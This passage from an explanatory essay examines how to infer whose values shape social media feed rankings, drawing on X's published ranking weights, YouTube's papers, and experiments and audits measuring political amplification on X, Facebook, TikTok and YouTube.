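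Reports are over 1,000 times rarer than likes, so if the average chance of a like is 2%, the average chance of a report is below 0.002%. Likes then add 0.01 to the average post's score, while reports subtract less than 0.005. The weight for reports is the largest in the table, but it affects a typical post less than the weight for likes, which is one of the smallest. X gives the rarity of reports as a reason for making their weight so large.

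A small weight can still have a large effect when the behaviour is common. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, notes that each predicted second of looking at a post has a weight of only 0.004. It also warns against using such figures to compare behaviours directly, because the model may rescale its predictions. Taken at face value, though, a ten-second look adds 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like, and people look at far more posts than they like. In 2023 Narayanan had welcomed the apparent absence of this signal from Twitter's formula, because counting looks rewards posts that people stare at but would never share. Staff later chose to add it, which is easy to overlook in a list sorted by size.

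Average predictions also don't show how much a signal affects the ranking, because a prediction changes the order of posts only when it differs between them. If every candidate post had the same predicted chance of a reply, even a reply weight of a million would leave the order unchanged. To measure a signal's effect, an auditor should multiply its weight by how much its prediction varies from post to post, but the published files don't include that variation.

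A weight can look odd for innocent reasons other than rarity. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) models a recommender that adds up weighted predictions of users' actions, and examines which weights are best for users and for the people who make the content. Both groups do better when the system favours actions that are good signs that a user values an item. Users also benefit when the system can predict those actions accurately, and producers benefit when the actions are hard to manipulate. In data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook, weights chosen to benefit users would also have reduced misinformation, although the method did not aim at that.

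By this reasoning, a team that gives a like a weight of 0.5 may care very much whether people like what they see, and regard the button as weak evidence of it. But to use the method, someone must first define what it means for a user to value an item, and that definition is as much a value judgment as any weight.

Exceptions to a weight are often more informative than the weight. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes one for replies in the August code. When two people follow each other and one writes an original post, the other's predicted reply counts 20 instead of 5. Staff raised only the reply term, so a friend's post gains little unless the model predicts a reply. They could have multiplied the whole score if they had wanted people to see more of their friends' posts. This suggests they wanted acquaintances to talk to each other, though more conversation is also good for business.

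A newer exception covers posts that solicit replies. X labels these posts and, according to Mick, describes the label as meaning that predicted replies don't count towards their rank. He could not confirm this rule was active because one switch is missing from the public code. If the rule is active, staff seem to want replies as a sign of something else, since they would have no reason to discount solicited replies if they wanted replies for their own sake.

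### What X published and what it kept back

The 2023 release lacked the trained models and the data behind them, which Narayanan says Twitter couldn't publish without violating users' privacy. It also lacked most of the code for training the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts. Staff changed the weights so often that Twitter kept them outside the code and had to publish them separately.

CSMaP describes labels in the same release that marked whether a post's author was Elon Musk, a prominent Democrat or a prominent Republican. They fed into the platform's testing system, which staff had used in the past to decide whether to launch a change. Twitter soon deleted the code. The labels measured how often the feed showed each group's posts and did not boost them. But people who check every experiment for its effect on Musk's posts plainly care what happens to those posts, and the weights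 in the ranking formula would not have revealed this.

X's January 2026 release left out the trained model, the weights, the training data and the advertising code. PPC Land points out that Musk had specifically promised the advertising code. X described the published model as "representative" of the one it used internally, apart from some adjustments for scale. Musk had also promised a new release every four weeks, but the next major one came almost four months later.

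The May 15 release added a small trained model, software for running the ranking from end to end, and a module that places advertisements, but the weights were still missing. Hello AI's *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm* traced them to a parameter file that X had not included. In the May code, weights are settings that staff can change on the live service without reinstalling the software, so even a complete copy of the program would not have contained their current values.

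In August, by contrast, X published the weights, the rules that hide posts, and the code it uses to train and run its ranking model. The codebase grew to between 10 and 15 times its earlier size, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also supplied synthetic data and smaller versions of the model for experiments. Outsiders can now check most of the choices that staff wrote down, but they can't retrain the model on real user behavior.

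Narayanan argues that data is much more important than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. If that is right, even a complete release of the code leaves out the data, where users have the most influence on the system.

Readers also have to trust that the published code is the code X runs. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk said in July he would open the entire codebase after a security review and invite outside reviewers to confirm that the running system matched it. *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) notes that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. Without that outside review, the August weights are good evidence only of what X says it does. An auditor can test them a little from outside, for instance by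 checking whether a third post from the same author drops as far as the code implies.

### Removing features leaves the target in place

X claims in the documentation for both the January and the May releases that it has removed every hand-engineered feature. A feature is a piece of information that engineers prepare for a model, such as the average number of likes on an author's recent posts. Twitter's old system used hundreds of them. The new model receives a record of what the user has done and learns which parts of it matter.

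The target determines what the model has to predict and what the formula rewards. A football club can stop telling its scouts what to look for in a player, but it still has to pay them by some measure. Scouts who earn a bonus for goals will bring back different players from scouts who earn one for tackles. Similarly, two teams could train identical networks on identical histories and end up with very different feeds if one rewarded replies and the other rewarded good survey answers.

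Removing features probably makes the target more important, because fewer hand-made judgements then affect the feed. It also makes the system harder to read. Leibniz-HBI argues that preferences once visible in the code may now be inside the trained model, where a reader sees only numbers.

Staff also kept a number of rules outside the model, and the August release gives their settings. The discount for repeated authors, for instance, multiplies the score of an author's *n*th post by:

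0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%, and none falls below 25%. With the August weights, post A from the earlier example scores 0.125 and post B scores 0.175. If post B is its author's second, its score drops to 0.109 and post A ranks first. That reversal comes from somebody at X deciding that variety was worth some lost engagement, not from users' behaviour.

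Other rules favour particular kinds of author. The system cuts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 25%, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that replies and reposts from followed accounts get the same cut. The system can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed.

The brand-safety step comes after these steps. The software identifies which of the ranked posts are suitable to appear beside advertisements, and it may then rearrange the posts so that advertisements appear only beside suitable ones. This is perhaps the easiest step in the system to attribute, because it serves advertisers and, through them, X, rather than helping to show users what they prefer.

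However, some written rules don't express the operator's own values. The August code includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations, and a comment above it quotes the relevant law. X wrote the filter, but the judgement behind it belongs mainly to Brazil's legislators.

### YouTube's published objectives

YouTube has not released its code in this way, but its engineers have published papers about their recommender. Rieder and colleagues use these papers to show how a researcher can look for values in a system at three levels. The first is the technical tradition, meaning the methods and assumptions that engineers everywhere inherit. The second is the local design conditions, which are the company's own goals, business and ways of testing. The third is the working system, which researchers study through its recommendations.

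Separating the levels prevents some mistakes about whose values a recommender reflects. Collaborative filtering ignores what an item is about, so a recommender built on it will too unless somebody adds a correction. A critic who finds this at YouTube has found a trait shared by thousands of other systems. The company is still answerable for choosing the method and leaving it uncorrected, but the finding is little evidence of what sets YouTube's staff apart. To learn that, a researcher has to look at the objectives they chose.

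*The YouTube Video Recommendation System* (Davidson and colleagues, 2010) describes a system meant to recommend videos that were fresh, diverse and relevant to what the user had recently done, and to help users understand why the site had suggested them. The system combined signs of a video's general quality, such as ratings and shares, with signs that it suited the user, and then limited how many videos could come from one channel. Davidson and colleagues judged the results largely by clicks, but also separately counted clicks that led people to watch a good part of the video.

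*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a ranking model trained to predict how long users would watch a video after being offered it, rather than whether they would click, because ranking by clicks often favoured deceptive videos that people didn't finish. Suppose YouTube offers each of two videos to 100 people. Ten people click on the first and watch for 30 seconds each, which averages 3 seconds per offer. Four people click on the second and watch for five minutes each, which averages 12 seconds per offer. Ranking by watch time would put the second video first, even though it got fewer clicks.

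The same paper describes a less famous choice the engineers made when training the model that selects candidate videos. They used a fixed number of examples from each user, so that a small group of very active viewers would not dominate what the model learned. This is close to one person, one vote, and it changes whose behaviour counts as "what users want". The headline objective alone does not reveal this choice.

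Zhao and colleagues, in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), added predictions of satisfaction, such as likes and ratings, to predictions of engagement. The system combines both into one score using weights that engineers tuned by hand. The engineers had to decide how many minutes of watching a like was worth, because no calculation could settle it, and the paper does not give the weights they chose.

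Zhao and colleagues, who were the operator's own engineers, also acknowledged that the ranking shapes the behaviour it learns from. Users may click on a video because the system placed it at the top, not because they like it best, and a model that learns from those clicks will repeat the earlier ranking's choices. The engineers therefore added a small separate component to estimate the effect of position, so that the system could leave that effect out when ranking.

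The three papers show that YouTube's staff chose and revised the objective, and that they recognised specific faults in the earlier measures. It is harder to tell what the staff valued, because at every stage the published reasons fit both concern for viewers and commercial interest. The change to watch time protected viewers from misleading titles, and it also suited a company that sells advertising on videos. Staff may have added satisfaction because they cared about viewers or because they believed satisfied viewers come back.

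### Where the written record gives out

A target stands in for something harder to measure, so its name doesn't necessarily describe the operator's goal. YouTube could have targeted minutes watched without anyone there thinking that minutes were good in themselves. We can't tell from the code whether the target is a good stand-in, because that depends on the users. But the documents can show whether staff corrected the target when it went wrong, as YouTube's did with clicks.

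Published explanations have a different weakness, because companies write them partly to look good. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* tells users that the company wants them to see content they "enjoy and find interesting". A few lines later, it says the system selects posts they are likely to engage with, and the first prediction it lists is how long they will spend looking. The stated aim might be sincere, but a company that cared only about engagement could publish the same page, so the page is weak evidence either way. An explanation deserves more trust when it commits the company to something against its interest that outsiders can check, such as a penalty on posts that bring in a lot of replies.

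Code, by contrast, can show exactly what a system does without showing why. Mick found a rule in X's December release that would cut the scores of certain posts from strangers by 70%, including posts with more than seven reposts for every hundred likes. X calls what the rule targets "negativity", and the rule is switched off. Staff may have tested it and found that it lowered the scores of harmless jokes or reduced the time people spent in the app, or they may plan to switch it on next month. Each explanation would imply something different about X's values, but the code would be the same. Only internal records, like those that have come to light about Facebook's 2018 change to its weights, could show which explanation is right.

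A reader also can't work out from the code how much a rule changes what people see. The code Twitter released in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan explains that this could less than double a post's audience or more than quadruple it, depending on the user and the post. A higher score changes who sees a post, their reactions change the next predictions, and those predictions change who sees it after that. Twitter could have measured the effect with an experiment that compared results with and without the multiplier, but outsiders would have had to measure the feeds.

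## Measuring what the ranking adds to a feed

To measure what a ranking rule does, an auditor needs a baseline feed to compare with the ranked one. Researchers mostly use posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first, because Twitter and other platforms worked this way before they introduced ranking. If angry posts make up a tenth of somebody's time-ordered feed and a fifth of their ranked feed, their choice of accounts alone doesn't explain the difference.

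### Amplification

Amplification is the extra reach that a set of posts gets from the ranking, as a proportion of its reach under the baseline:

amplification = (reach under ranking ÷ reach under baseline) − 1

Reach here means the share of people who see at least one of the posts in a given period. Suppose 1,000 people have a time-ordered feed and 4,000 have a ranked one. On Monday, 100 people with the time-ordered feed and 600 with the ranked feed see a post by the same political party. The party reaches 10% of people in the time-ordered feed and 15% in the ranked feed, so its amplification is 0.15 ÷ 0.10 − 1 = 0.5, or 50%. A negative figure would mean that the ranking reduced the party's reach.

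Every party can have positive amplification at once, because people tend to spend longer on a ranked feed and somebody who scrolls further is more likely to come across any given party. A positive figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the ranking favours a party, and it is more informative to compare the parties' figures with each other than with zero.

Some researchers instead compare each type of post's share of the feed, which largely removes the effect of longer scrolling. But because shares must add up to 100%, a ranking that adds football clips lowers the share of other posts even if it doesn't penalise them.

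Percentages can also make small changes in rare content look large. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024. A language model controlled each account, playing a person with a set background and politics. They found that the ranked feed amplified toxic posts by 39% and political posts by 14%. In the time-ordered feed, 3.9% of posts were toxic and 38% were political, so the ranking added about 1.5 toxic posts per hundred and more than 5 political ones.

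### Twitter's own experiment

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the old time-ordered feed and tracked a random 4% who had the ranked feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Belli and colleagues, a team from Twitter and universities, used these groups to study political posts between April and August 2020. The time-ordered group included nearly two million accounts that were active each day. The researchers counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

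The researchers examined 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. In every country except Germany, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing party. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

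The researchers also found that far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate parties in the same country, and that neither governments nor oppositions had a consistent advantage. When they compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between a politician's party and their amplification.

This is possible because politicians in the same party may share an audience. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and the ranking doubles every politician's reach, from 10% of people under the baseline to 20%. Under the baseline, nobody sees both politicians from the same party, so each party reaches 20% of people. Under the ranking, party A's politicians both reach the same 20% of people, while party B's reach two separate groups. Party A still reaches 20%, so its amplification is zero, but party B now reaches 40%, so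 its amplification is 100%. The gap comes entirely from the overlap between the audiences of party A's politicians.

Huszár and his co-authors could not say what caused the rightward skew. They suggested that parties might use Twitter differently, and left the mechanism to later research. They also warned that ranking indirectly affected people with time-ordered feeds, who saw posts that people with ranked feeds had found and retweeted, so they thought their figures probably understated the true effects.

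Twitter has since replaced the ranking system in this study. That system already amplified right-wing parties more than left-wing ones in 2020, well before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences can't explain that skew, though they could have affected what happened later.

### What the ranking on X changed in 2023

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment run without X's cooperation. The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed the study in the summer of 2023. When it began, 76% were using the ranked feed, the default, and 24% the time-ordered one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 85% said they did so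 always or most of the time.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts each feed would have shown them. The researchers could therefore compare the two feeds for the same person following the same accounts. They used a language model to label the posts by politics and type of account.

| Kind of post | Share of time-ordered feed | Share of ranked feed | Estimated difference, in points |
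|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +2.9 |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +1.0 |
| By conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% | +2.8 |
| By liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% | +3.1 |
| By news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | −15.5 |
| By entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +9.1 |

The estimates in the last column come from comparisons within each person, so they differ slightly from a simple subtraction of the averages.

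The ranking changed the mix of accounts much more than the political balance. News outlets lost more than half their share of the feed, and entertainment accounts gained the most. The share of conservative posts rose by 2.9 percentage points (a 19.9% relative increase) and that of liberal posts by 1.0 (3.1%). Liberal posts were still almost twice as common as conservative ones in the ranked feed, probably in part because the participants included more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

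The researchers then tested whether the feeds had changed people's opinions. They give most effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The 95% intervals show the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Effect of switching ranking on | 95% interval | Effect of switching ranking off |
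|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 | −0.06, not significant |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 | +0.04, not significant |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.00, not significant |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 | +0.01, not significant |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 | +0.02, not significant |
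| Partisanship and polarisation | 0.00 | not significant | 0.00, not significant |

Among people who began on the time-ordered feed, 25.2% of those moved to the ranked feed ended up regarding the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The estimated difference is 5.5 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 10.2). People moved to the ranked feed were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively (interval 1.8 to 13.0).

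Several of these intervals come close to zero, so some of the true effects could be very small. The combined measure is the strongest evidence of a shift because it doesn't depend on selecting the questions that happened to show one. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

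The ranking did not change which party people identified with and had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Seven weeks may be long enough to change someone's opinion of a news story but not their attachment to a party.

### Why switching the ranking off changed so little

Switching the ranking on moved people to the right, but switching it off didn't move them back. This surprised the researchers at first, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026).

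They think newly followed accounts are a large part of the reason. People who moved to the ranked feed became 3.7 percentage points (0.5 to 7.0) more likely to follow conservative accounts, and the rise was especially clear for conservative activists. Someone who finds and follows an activist through the ranked feed will still see that activist's posts after returning to time order, so switching the ranking off doesn't restore the feed they had before it was first turned on.

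The asymmetry may also arise because the two groups differed to begin with. The effect of switching the ranking on was measured in the 1,206 participants who had already chosen the time-ordered feed over the default. They were older and better educated than the others, and more of them used X for serious news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences they had not measured, such as a stronger desire for control. The university's announcement states that the followed accounts explain the asymmetry, whereas the article says only that they help to explain it. A study that switched the ranking on and later off for the same people would be a better test.

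The earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Andrew Guess and colleagues ran with Meta during the 2020 American election, tested only the effect of switching the ranking off. For three months, the researchers replaced some consenting users' ranked feeds with time-ordered ones. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

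The Meta result is consistent with the experiment on X, where switching off the ranking had no effect on attitudes either. If the explanation based on followed accounts is correct, we can learn little from the Meta result about how ranking affected people when they first encountered it. Meta's users had used ranked feeds for years and may have found many of the accounts they followed through them. The effects of ranking may also differ between the platforms.

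On Facebook, political content rose by 15.2% when people moved to a time-ordered feed, so the ranking had been reducing it, whereas X's ranking increased it in 2023. Facebook's time-ordered feed also showed 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% less uncivil content. These results would support a critic who said Facebook's ranking made the feed ruder, and they would also support Meta if it defended the ranking as a filter against unreliable sources.

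### Choosing the baseline

A time-ordered feed favours accounts that post often. Suppose a user follows one newspaper, which posts 40 times a day, and ten friends, who each post once a day. The newspaper fills 80% of the time-ordered feed. The ranked feed shows 20 posts by the newspaper, 10 by friends and 20 by strangers, so the newspaper's share is 40%. Its amplification relative to time order is −50%, and its editor could complain that the ranking suppresses the paper.

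Another auditor might choose a baseline that gives each followed account an equal turn. The newspaper's share would then be one in eleven, or about 9%. The same ranked feed would amplify it by 340%, and the friends could complain of losing exposure instead. The result depends on the baseline, and neither baseline is obviously neutral.

This problem affects the largest number in the X study. News outlets tend to post around the clock, so part of their 15.5-point fall may come from losing the advantage that time order gives them rather than from any penalty in the ranking. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), another study of Twitter, similarly found that news outlets were far more dominant in the time-ordered feed, and noted that this feed is susceptible to spam from accounts that post constantly.

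The usual comparison also changes both the order of the posts and the pool they come from, since X's ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Morosini and colleagues point out that their amplification figures reflect both changes. To isolate the effect of the ordering, an auditor would compare the ranked feed with a random selection from the same candidate posts, but usually only the operator has the list of candidates.

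Earlier ranking can also change the baseline. By the end of the X experiment, conservative accounts' share of posts in the time-ordered feed was 9 percentage points (2.6 to 15.5), or about 60%, higher for people who had been moved to the ranked feed than for those who had stayed on time order. Suppose conservative posts make up 20% of a ranked feed and 10% of the baseline, which gives an amplification of 100%. If the ranking then leads the user to follow more conservative accounts and the baseline rises to 16%, amplification falls to 25%. The ranking appears much less influential, even though the ranked feed is the same and its influence on the user has grown.

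Audits that use automated accounts have the same difficulty. The accounts in the Morosini audit followed users from X's page of suggestions, so X had influenced their time-ordered feeds before the measurements started.

People who post also adapt to the ranking. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the first ten posts in the ranked and time-ordered feeds of 806 Twitter users and found that the ranked feed contained angrier and more partisan posts. But if people have learned to write angry posts because the ranking rewards such posts, those posts will appear in time-ordered feeds too, and the comparison will understate the ranking's long-term effect.

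An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds can't show what would happen if everybody's feed changed. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) tried to estimate this in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, using a model fitted to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. In their simulation, giving everyone a time-ordered feed lowered engagement, spread each user's attention over more accounts and made audiences less separate. Experiments on individuals would miss that last effect, because it is a property of the whole network. However, the simulation assumes the politicians and outlets would post the same things, so it can't show how they would adapt to the new feed.

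The right baseline therefore depends on the question. Time order suits a user who wants to know what they would see if they switched the ranking off today. A regulator investigating a change to one weight should ask for the same ranking with the old weight. To investigate whether a feed serves its users, researchers can compare it with the posts that users say they want, a comparison that Milli and her co-authors also tried. An auditor should at least report whether the sign of the result changes under another reasonable baseline.

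### Three readings of the same table

The figures for X's feed in 2023 fit at least three accounts of whose values were at work.

The results fit a political preference by the operator. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of political posts for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for everyone else. Musk had owned the company for more than six months by then, although he did not endorse Trump until a year later. If staff had quietly raised the scores of conservative posts, the table might look much like this. Liberal activists also gained, which makes a crude partisan boost less likely, but staff could have favoured one side while also pursuing engagement.

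These results also fit a ranking that promotes whatever engages people. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the time-ordered feed. Some of this gap arises because the time-ordered feed shows newer posts, which have had less time to collect likes, but the gap is very large. Activists on both sides gained from the ranking, as did entertainment. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the engaging political content on X happened to be more conservative at the time, and that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of competition for attention.

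The fall in news shows how such a by-product could arise. Liberal news outlets dropped from 8.5% of the feed to 3.7%, and conservative ones from 3.2% to 1.3%. The ranking cut both groups' shares by a similar proportion, between 55% and 60%. But because liberal outlets started with a larger share, their fall was about 3 percentage points larger, which is more than the 1.9-point gap between the gains of conservative and liberal posts overall. A rule that demoted all news outlets equally could therefore move a feed to the right without taking politics into account.

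The answer changes, however, when we compare proportional increases instead of percentage points. If news outlets are left out, conservative posts rose from about 11.4% of the feed to 15.8%, a 39% increase, while liberal posts rose from 23.5% to 29.3%, a 25% increase. Something besides the demotion of news seems to have helped conservative posts.

A ranking may amplify some kinds of content because of users' habits. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), critics of automated audits often argue that a ranking reflects preferences learned from many users, so an auditor who doesn't account for how users behave can't conclude that the algorithm itself amplifies a kind of content. If conservative activists wrote posts that drew more replies, or their readers replied more readily, a model trained on those replies would promote their posts. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist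 quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, expects the ranking to amplify conservative voices in countries where the most active and polarising voices are conservative.

The 2024 audit of X is evidence against a simple version of this account, in which each user gets more of what they like. X's ranked feeds amplified right-leaning posts by 22.3% for left-leaning accounts and by 24.5% for right-leaning ones. Left-leaning posts got no significant boost even among left-leaning accounts, and fell by 17% among right-leaning ones. Morosini and colleagues conclude that the ranking boosted right-leaning posts for users in general, rather than matching posts to each user's politics.

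But a general lift could still come from users, because the model learns from everyone on the platform. The audit's accounts were all new, so the model had little of their behaviour to learn from and may have relied more on what was popular with other users. To separate the operator's choices from users' habits, researchers need to compare conservative and liberal posts that draw similar engagement, for instance with regressions.

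### Mistaking a skew for an ideology

The most common error in interpreting these studies is to treat a measured skew as proof of a political belief. Writers usually make this error in small steps. They start with the measurement, that conservative posts appeared more often in the ranked feed, then go beyond it by calling the algorithm conservative and finally by describing what X wants.

This error often comes with a careless use of percentages. Conservative posts made up about a sixth of X's ranked feed, which readers wouldn't guess from "conservative posts rose by 20%". Amplification is the difference between two feeds, so a mostly liberal feed can have a conservative skew. The skew can also depend on who assigned the political labels. Huszár and his co-authors' results for links to left-wing American news sites changed noticeably depending on which of two organisations' media bias ratings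 they used.

A simple check is whether a ranking rule that made no use of politics would produce the same table if, say, news outlets posted constantly and leaned liberal, and conservative activists were unusually good at provoking replies. If it would, the table can't by itself support a claim about the operator's ideology.

Companies can make the opposite mistake. If X showed that the whole skew came from engagement, it could answer the charge of partisanship, but the people in the experiment would still have changed their opinions. Similarly, the result from Meta's platforms doesn't show that ranking has no political influence, because it covers only what happened when experienced users switched ranking off.

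A finding of no skew is also weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems. Suppose one party's posts draw fewer replies, and staff who support that party raise the posts' scores just enough to make up the difference. An auditor would measure equal amplification for both parties, even though staff had changed the ranking for political reasons.

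## Separating the ranking rule from users, posters and the owner

A skew in a feed can come from the ranking rule, from what people post, from how readers react, or from an owner who takes part in the conversation. Researchers try to separate these causes by comparing accounts that behave alike, or by changing one cause while holding the others fixed. They have learned a good deal about particular causes this way, but the causes often affect the feed through one another, and when they do, no method can assign a single correct percentage of the skew to each.

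### Comparing accounts that behave alike

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, by Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, reanalysed the ranked and time-ordered feeds that Milli and her co-authors collected from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Most participants leaned left, so the researchers matched each of the 188 right-leaning ones with a left-leaning person of similar background. They counted how many of these 376 people saw each account in each feed.

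Right-leaning accounts did better in the ranked feed and left-leaning accounts did worse, whichever party the reader supported. In the full sample, right-leaning accounts appeared in Democrats' ranked feeds about twice as often as expected from the accounts those readers followed, and in Republicans' about 13% more often. But the accounts that did worst included The Onion, the Associated Press and the BBC, and many of those that did best were provocateurs. This suggested that the ranking might be responding to how accounts behaved rather than to their politics.

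To test this, the researchers used a regression, which estimates how an outcome differs between accounts that differ in one respect and match in the others. The outcome was the change in how many participants saw an account when the ranking was on. The regression covered 2,667 accounts and included each account's followers, verification, politics, links and images, along with the share of its posts that a language model labelled as stirring up conflict and whether Elon Musk had replied to or reposted it since buying the company.

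Among accounts that matched on everything else, right-leaning ones gained no more visibility than neutral ones. Accounts that posted more agitating material gained visibility, as did accounts that Musk had interacted with. Accounts with official business or government verification lost visibility, as did those that posted more about politics. On average, 30% of a right-leaning account's posts were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones, so a ranking that rewarded agitation would have favoured the right even if it ignored political leaning.

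Only half of the political skew had disappeared. Left-leaning accounts still lost visibility compared with neutral accounts that matched them on every other measure. Something the regression left out must account for that loss. It could be an unmeasured feature of the accounts or a rule in the system.

TikTok's recommendations showed a partisan skew even after researchers accounted for engagement. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained automated accounts on up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos each, then recorded TikTok's recommendations for six days. Across 323 runs, Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material that matched their party than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts also received more material from the other side, mostly attacks on Democrats.

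Ibrahim and colleagues then built 48 models of a ranking that responded only to visible engagement, such as likes, comments and plays. The real skew was substantially larger than these models predicted, so visible engagement is not enough to explain it. They could not tell whether the rest came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else. A video's like count also depends on how widely TikTok has already shown it, so comparing videos with equal numbers of likes may remove some of the ranking's own effect.

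### When the owner is also a user

The same difficulty is greater for the attention Musk received. Of the 376 matched participants, 94 saw his account in the time-ordered feeds and 179 saw it in the ranked feeds. His centrality, a measure of how widely the participants saw an account, rose from 0.27 to 0.52. The centrality of President Biden's official account, which ranked second, stayed at about 0.2.

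Musk had interacted with 99 of the 588 right-leaning accounts in the regression (17%) but only 28 of the 671 left-leaning ones (4%). If his interactions had been unrelated to political leaning, the expected numbers would have been about 48 and 55. On average, an interaction was associated with 1.5 more participants seeing the account in the ranked feed, or about four in every thousand.

An invented example illustrates what happens when a regression controls for partisan attention. A platform has 100 right-leaning and 100 left-leaning accounts. The owner replies to 50 of the right-leaning accounts because he agrees with them, and to none of the left-leaning ones. Each reply brings an account ten extra readers, and nothing else affects reach. Right-leaning accounts therefore gain five readers on average, and left-leaning accounts gain none.

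A researcher who controls for the owner's replies compares only accounts that received the same attention from the owner. The right-leaning accounts the owner ignored gained nothing, like the left-leaning ones, so the political gap vanishes from the regression even though the owner's politics caused all of it. The replies are a mediator, a step on the path from a cause to its effect, and controlling for a mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it.

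Whether to control for the owner's attention therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know. An engineer should control for it when asking whether the ranking treats left and right differently given the same attention from the owner, but a regulator asking whether the owner's politics changed what people saw should not. Efstratiou and colleagues answered something close to the engineer's question, so their result doesn't rule out an effect of the owner's politics.

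It doesn't confirm the suspicion either, because Musk was a user as well as the owner, and more of the participants followed him than any other account. When he replies to a post, many people see it and some react, so the model learns to predict more reactions. A left-wing film star with the same following could lift left-wing accounts under the same ranking rule. That lift would come from the star's fame, whereas an instruction to boost Musk's posts, which press reports alleged, would be the operator's decision.

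The cause might also run the other way. If Musk replied to whatever appeared in his own ranked feed, the ranking would have directed his attention to accounts that were already gaining reach. The accounts he interacted with were also more agitating than others, so their style may explain some of the benefit that seems to come from his attention. The researchers warn that their findings are not necessarily causal. A better test would measure whether accounts' reach rose after his first reply, and compare them with accounts that another celebrity replied to.

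### Bots that stop copying a person

Viewers on YouTube choose what to watch next, so a person who watches extreme videos may have followed the recommendations or ignored them. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of the recommendations from viewers' own choices, using automated accounts that begin by copying a real person and then stop copying them.

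The researchers selected 125 viewing histories, each 120 videos long, from a panel of Americans who had agreed to let a company record their browsing. They deliberately included many histories from heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are rare. For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four.

One bot then went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three chose by simple rules. One always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and another picked at random from the homepage. The researchers scored every video by the politics of its channel and subtracted:

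preference = score of what the person watched − score of what the rule-following bot watched

Across 1,304 runs, the rule-following bots ended up with videos that were less partisan than the person's, the opposite of what we would expect if the recommendations had been pulling people to extremes. The estimated baseline gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top recommendation and 0.016 for the random sidebar choice, on a scale where videos typically differ from the average by 0.08. The gap was small for centrists and large for people who watched the most far-right material. An extra experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

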